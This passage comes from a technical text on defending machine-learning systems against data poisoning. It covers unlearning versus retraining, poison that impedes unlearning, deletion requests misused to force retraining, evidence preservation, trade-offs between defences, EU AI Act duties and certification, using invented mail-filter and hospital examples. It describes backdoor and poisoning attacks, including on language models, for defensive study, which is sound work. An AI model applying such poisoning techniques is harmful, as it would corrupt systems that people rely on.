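Full retraining is the obvious choice for the mail filter, which retrains every week anyway. Unlearning is more attractive for a model that took months to train. An operator who uses partition voting can retrain only the sub-models trained on poisoned data, which in the clinic case would be all of them.

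Full retraining also fails if enough poison stays in the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that unidentified poison puts the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned reports and the trace found 96.8% of them, 32 would remain, which may be enough for a backdoor. The missed examples may be less effective than average. When Shan and colleagues removed the examples their trace had missed in the eyeglasses attack, the attack's success rate fell by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points when they removed an equal number of random poisoned examples. However, that test left the rest of the poison in place, so it doesn't show whether the missed examples alone could sustain a backdoor.

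According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), Cao and Yang first proposed unlearning in 2015, and it became more important with privacy laws that let people ask companies to delete their data. Removing poison proved harder. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget.

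Later results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier after label flipping and backdoor attacks, assuming the operator already knows which examples are poisoned. One method could not maintain the classifier's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000 (10% of the training set). Another, which pushes many of the model's parameters to zero, struck the best balance between forgetting the flipped labels and keeping accuracy. Success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack, so good results on one kind of poison do not reliably predict results on another.

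Schoepf and Foster designed their method for the more realistic case where the operator has found only some of the poison. It removed more of the poison's effect than an earlier method and reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. Even the smaller loss, if it is in percentage points, would put the mail filter below its accuracy limit.

An attacker can also slow unlearning. Some methods estimate how far the adjusted model has drifted from a properly retrained one, and retrain from scratch when this error passes a limit. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), Marchant and colleagues designed poison that inflates the error, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that it significantly impeded unlearning. Suppose the limit is 1 and deleting an ordinary report adds 0.001 to the error, so the operator can delete 1,000 reports between retrainings. If deleting a poisoned report adds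 0.6, every second deletion forces a full retraining. Someone with 1,000 accounts could then use the privacy right to deletion to attack availability, since one request from each account would cause 500 retrainings. Handling each week's requests together would prevent most of these retrainings, but honest users would wait up to a week.

An operator can also falsely claim to have unlearned a record by presenting a forged training history that omits it, while leaving the model unchanged. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, designed to resist two known ways of forging a history.

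### When deletion destroys evidence

Suppose the clinic's attacker learns of the investigation and asks the operator to delete all its data on the 1,000 accounts. If the operator complies at once, it loses the false reports and the account records, but the deployed filter still blocks the letters. Staff can no longer run a trace that needs the full training set or show who supplied the poison. If they also make the filter unlearn the reports, they lose the faulty behaviour that proved there was an attack.

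Honest deletions also make tracing and repair harder. If patients delete the corrections they filed, the operator loses evidence against the false reports and the examples it needs to repair the filter. The dataset will no longer match its original hash, although with a separate hash for each report, the operator could still confirm that 200 reports are missing and the other 999,800 are unchanged. If a log combines each report with a secret random number, deleting that number protects the person's privacy but makes it impossible to prove later that a surviving copy was in the dataset.

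UTrace avoids part of the conflict by saving a compressed record of how each example changed the model during training, so tracing still works after owners delete their data. Each server holds only a piece of each record, and none can read the records alone. However, the records come from people's data and might reveal something about it, so someone who asked for deletion could reasonably object to keeping them. The records can be used to score each owner, but they cannot show a court what a false report said.

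A short, narrow hold seems the best compromise where the law permits it. The operator would immediately take the disputed reports out of training, which gives an honest user much of what a deletion request is meant to achieve. A separate custodian would keep sealed copies of those reports, the account records and the faulty version of the model until the investigation ends or a fixed deadline passes, and then delete them. The hold should cover only the accounts and dates involved in the incident. Otherwise, an operator could use one suspected attack as a reason to keep everyone's mail indefinitely.

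### Retesting before release

Staff should test the repaired filter on letters not used in the trace. If they check only the letter the clinic first complained about, a repair that fixed only that letter would pass. About 300 new letters from the clinic would be enough, as in the earlier tests on hospital mail. If the attack used a trigger phrase, they should also test similar phrases.

The repair may also have caused damage, so staff should repeat the tests from before deployment, including those for speed, calibration and important groups. They should look most closely at groups that lost honest reports along with the poison. Comparing the new filter with the rolled-back version on the same messages helps separate the effects of the repair from changes in the mail.

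The operator also has to address how the poison got in. If the 1,000 accounts can still file reports that go straight into training, the next weekly retraining may bring the attack back.

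## Setting priorities when the properties conflict

Once the operator has repaired the filter, someone must decide which failures to tolerate, because using every defence described so far would create new problems. Private training lowers accuracy, secure aggregation hides malicious participants, and the records that identify an attacker also identify patients.

### Which conflicts are real

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues write that it "may not be possible" to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI together, though this is often summarised as a firm rule. They name trade-offs between explainability and robustness and between privacy and fairness. They add that systems tuned only for accuracy tend to do worse on robustness and fairness. Much of the research on accuracy and robustness concerns inputs that an attacker alters after training, so it doesn't settle whether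 the two conflict under poisoning.

For poisoning, the best-established conflict is between keeping data private from the server and resisting hostile participants. Allouah and colleagues proved that achieving both adds an unavoidable error, provided the participants do not communicate with one another. With a trusted server, theorems suggest that the two goals are compatible. Privacy can also conflict with accountability, because if the operator deletes the only record linking a report to an account, nobody can later tell who filed it.

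Other conflicts are based on measurements, such as the accuracy lost to private training and certified voting, or the training data that explanations leaked. Another dataset or a better method could change these results. Some of the accuracy lost to voting may be permanent, but only if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true.

Some conflicts exist mostly because of the limits of current methods. Hiding contributors' data used to make it impossible to trace the contributors behind an attack. UTrace can do both, but slowly and only for crude attacks. The supposed conflict between interpretability and robustness is the least clear for poisoning, because simple classifiers can be easier to damage but also easier to check.

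### A decision procedure

Vassilev and colleagues suggest comparing defences on all the attributes and rejecting any that another defence beats on one attribute and at least matches on the rest. Suppose one filter is 99% accurate and lets staff trace 90% of false reports, while a second is 98.5% accurate and lets them trace 80%. Nobody should choose the second, because it is worse on both. A third filter that is 98.2% accurate and lets staff trace 99% is less accurate than the first but better for tracing, so organisations can't choose between those two by mathematics alone. The researchers deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide, and they recommend no level of acceptable risk because it depends so much on the use.

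The following procedure can.

1. List the people whom each failure would hurt, and how badly.
2. Set a minimum for each property, in a form that somebody can measure.
3. Discard every combination of controls that misses a minimum.
4. Compare the rest by cost, counting money, staff time, energy and the burden on honest users.

The operator then writes down the risk it has accepted and the events that would reopen the decision.

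Minimums prevent excellent privacy from making up for a filter that loses hospital letters, which a simpler weighted score would allow. They are somewhat crude, since a filter with 97.9% accuracy fails a 98% minimum even if it is better in every other way. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison with each minimum moved slightly. If moving a minimum changes the choice, that minimum deserves the most debate. If no combination meets every minimum, the operator can redesign the service, openly lower a minimum after consulting the people it protects, or not deploy the classifier.

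### What each control does

The table summarises the evidence from the earlier sections. A dash means little direct effect.

| Control | Availability | Integrity | Reliability | Privacy | Accountability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of who supplied what | — | Helps | — | Harms | Helps | Helps |
| Limit on reports per contributor | Depends | Depends | Depends | — | — | — |
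| Sanitisation | Depends | Depends | Depends | — | Depends | — |
| Voting among sub-models | Harms | Helps | Depends | — | — | Harms |
| Differentially private training | Harms | Depends | Depends | Helps | — | — |
| Robust aggregation | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | — | — |
| Secure aggregation | — | Harms | — | Helps | Harms | — |
| Tests on important groups | Helps | Helps | Helps | Depends | — | — |
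| Explanations | — | Depends | — | Depends | Depends | Helps |
| Tracing from stored data | — | Helps | — | Harms | Depends | Helps |
| Rollback | Helps | Depends | Depends | Harms | Depends | — |
| Deleting people's records | — | Depends | — | Helps | Harms | — |

How a defence affects each property depends largely on the conditions in which it is used. A limit per contributor fails once the attacker has enough accounts, and private training fails once there is enough poisoned data. Sanitisation preserves evidence only if staff quarantine the data they remove rather than deleting it. Robust aggregation reduces accuracy, so it is worth using only if somebody is likely to sabotage the training. The effect of explanations depends on who sees them. Rollback harms privacy because old versions of the model are still influenced by records that people have since had deleted.

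### What the law and standards require

The law sets some of the minimums. The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices, but not ordinary spam filters.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their data. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life, and another article requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. These logs mainly cover the system in use, so they don't replace a record of who supplied each training example. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent,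 detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and model poisoning. It sets no poisoning rate that a system must withstand, so the provider has to choose one and justify it.

None of the three articles is binding yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the changes partly to late technical standards. It does not change the wording of Articles 12 and 15. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

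The same regulation moves the permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extends it to operators of AI systems outside the high-risk group. These operators may process such data only exceptionally, when strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. This could help an operator check whether sanitisation removes one ethnic group's reports more often than others'.

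A further change lets some products satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Manufacturers must still consider poisoning, because one condition is that they demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so their makers can't use this route.

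Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. There are exceptions, including one for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim, which may justify keeping the data briefly during an investigation. The regulation does not specify what erasure means for a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. An operator who deletes a report and retrains on the remaining data can make a good case that the new version complies. The 20 older versions kept for rollback are harder to defend, so the operator should keep only as many as it needs.

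Providers that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, but no standard on poisoning yet gives them that presumption. The European Parliament reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. For practical guidance, operators can use the British government's 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Under the code, developers should document where public training data came from, publish hashes of the model components they share, and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. The European standards body ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on the same principles.

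### Minimums for two deployments

The mail filter and a classifier that looks for tumours in scans need different minimums. In the second example, also invented, 20 hospitals train one model together but are not allowed to share patients' records.

| Property | Mail filter | Hospital classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | At most 0.5% of legitimate mail blocked, 98% accuracy, 99% of messages within a minute, 3 joules per message | A result within an hour |
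| Integrity | At most two errors on 300 messages from each important group | At least 95% of confirmed tumours found, even if two hospitals are hostile |
| Reliability | Confidence within three points of accuracy in each group | The same, at every hospital |
| Privacy | Engineers see codes instead of names, and outsiders see no reports | Records stay in the hospital, and nobody sees one hospital's update outside an investigation |
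| Accountability | Staff and a trustee can trace any report to an account for 90 days | An auditor can recover any hospital's update for three years |
| Interpretability | A short reason and a way to appeal | The radiologist sees which part of the scan mattered |

### The mail filter

If integrity fails, patients miss appointments and people receive convincing fraud. A privacy failure exposes who attends the clinic, and a careless investigation cuts innocent people off from their mail. The operator can identify accounts and retrain within hours, so once it learns of the damage, it can undo most of it quickly.

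The basic package consists of records of origin with split custody, limits on each account and on linked accounts, quarantine for suspect reports, tests on important groups, and rollback. Suppose that it meets every minimum and takes 40 hours of staff time a week. The operator considers four alternatives:

- Adding private training at ε = 8 would probably miss the 98% minimum for accuracy, though the operator should confirm this on its own mail before ruling the method out.
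- Adding a vote of 100 sub-models on all mail would use 200 joules per message, far over the limit.
- Adding a vote on hospital mail alone would raise average energy use by at most about 0.2 joules per message, which is affordable. But hospitals account for about 1,000 of the week's reports, so each sub-model would learn from about ten, and the certificates would still be far too weak against someone with 1,000 accounts.
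- Training on users' phones with secure aggregation would protect their mail better, but nobody could trace a false report to an account.

The operator chooses the basic package and accepts three risks. An attacker with enough stolen accounts could block mail from a small, untested group until somebody complains. A backdoor with an unusual trigger could escape the operator's tests. An engineer and the trustee could work together to identify who filed a report.

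The operator reconsiders the decision when adding a new data source or a new downloaded model, when linked accounts supply more than 1% of a week's reports, or when a poisoned version stays in service for over a week. The operator would also reconsider it if a private training method lowered accuracy by less than one point.

### The hospital classifier

A missed tumour can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A leak exposes medical records, and a wrong accusation could drive a hospital out of the project. The classifier only decides the order in which a radiologist reads all the scans. This limits the harm from an error, although a delay can be serious too.

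With only 20 participants, even one hostile hospital has a lot of influence. Suppose the hospitals test five designs on 1,000 confirmed tumours. Each hospital tests its own cases and sends only the numbers of tumours detected and missed. In half of the trials, two hospitals sabotage the training.

| Design | Tumours found, all honest | Tumours found, two hostile | Minimum missed |
|---|---|---|---|
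| The server averages updates it can see | 98% | 61% | Privacy and integrity |
| Secure aggregation of all 20 updates | 98% | 61% | Integrity |
| Secure aggregation in five groups, then the median | 97% | 96% | None |
| The same, with noise for differential privacy | 94% | 93% | Integrity |
| Twenty separate models that vote | 93% | 92% | Integrity |

The figures are invented, and the first to check is the one-point loss from using the median. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, taking the median of individual updates caused a much larger loss. The loss may be smaller when the median is taken over groups of four hospitals, because each group's total already averages out some of the differences between hospitals.

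The hospitals choose the third design. Two hostile hospitals can corrupt at most two of the five groups, so they cannot control the median, though they can still nudge it. The server draws new groups every round. If one hospital is hostile and its group's total looks odd in three rounds, the average number of innocent hospitals that shared its group all three times is

> 19 × (3/19)³ ≈ 0.07

so the pattern usually points to a single suspect. A quiet backdoor may never make a total look odd. For that case, the server keeps every signed, masked update, and each pair of hospitals keeps the secret numbers it used. An auditor can collect those numbers from the suspect's partners, unmask the update and repeat the training step inside the suspect's own building. Keeping the numbers for three years also gives anyone who steals them longer to misuse them.

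Having the hospitals' own models vote would have been simpler than using a shared model, and it would have tied each vote to a named hospital. But voting found too few tumours because each model learned from only one hospital's cases. The hospitals can still run their own models and investigate when these disagree with the shared model more than usual.

The main risk the hospitals accept is to privacy. Membership inference worked well in groups of about this size, so a dishonest participant could probably tell whether a scan it already holds was also in another hospital's training data. Adding noise would limit this, but in the trial it caused the classifier to miss about 30 more tumours in every 1,000. The hospitals also accept that three hostile members could defeat the median.

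The decision reopens if an audit finds two hospitals compromised, if the version with noise reaches 95%, if a hospital changes its scanners, or if the law changes. Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that both the AI Act and the EU's medical-device rules apply to such products. The EU is now revising the device rules, and the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations whose members earn money from independent tests, warned that day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such tests could create new risks for patients. Because the rules are still being revised, the hospitals would be unwise to assume that the 2028 date and duties are final.

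### Certifying a model that keeps changing

Hospitals and regulators may want an outside body to confirm that a classifier meets its minimums. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step scheme. The assessor chooses the properties and defines them for the case at hand, selects checks from a catalogue of 21, collects evidence, and compares it with criteria fixed in advance. If the evidence meets them, the assessor issues a report. The catalogue covers reliability, transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness, with checks for data collection, training and evaluation.

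Their example, a model that hospitals train together to outline tumours in MRI scans, is close to the hospital case. The data check passes if the scans come from at least three manufacturers' machines and include three specified types of image. The training check passes if the developers tuned the settings with a particular systematic search. The evaluation check passes if somebody has compared the shared model with one trained centrally.

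These criteria are clear, but a poisoned model could meet all of them. The last requires only a comparison, whatever its result. A central model also needs pooled data, and hospitals that cannot share records would have to find that data elsewhere. The catalogue includes checks for incorrect labels and reliance on irrelevant patterns, but none in which an assessor adds poisoned data and measures the effect. A certificate for resistance to poisoning should state the attack tested, the number of poisoned examples, the groups examined and the result. Anisetti and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and accept that properties can conflict, for example when stronger privacy reduces transparency. They leave such conflicts to be settled by the priorities of each field and its regulations.

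Retraining invalidates some kinds of evidence behind a certificate but not others. Test results describe one set of parameters, so they lapse when the parameters change. Certificates from voting also lapse, because the new sub-models may vote differently. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so it holds for each new version trained the same way, although the total ε grows when the operator reuses records. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, remains valid after retraining because it covers the organisation's practices. For the same reason, it guarantees little about any one model.

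Under the AI Act, a certificate for a regulated product can last up to five years, in which time the hospitals would train ten versions if they retrained twice a year. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Poisoned data introduced during a planned retraining could therefore ruin the model while the certificate stays valid. The European Commission's reform proposal would also remove fixed five-year recertification for medical devices, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

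An assessor can handle this by splitting the certificate into two parts. One part covers the training procedure and the tests that every version must pass before release. The other identifies a single version by the hash of its parameters and expires when the operator replaces that version. The hospitals could have an outsider test each new version. A three-week assessment of the mail filter, however, would always finish after the tested version had been replaced, so the operator would have to run the release tests itself and keep the evidence. An auditor could then check the evidence for a random sample of versions. If the operator had skipped the tests on five of the year's 52 versions, a sample of ten would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.
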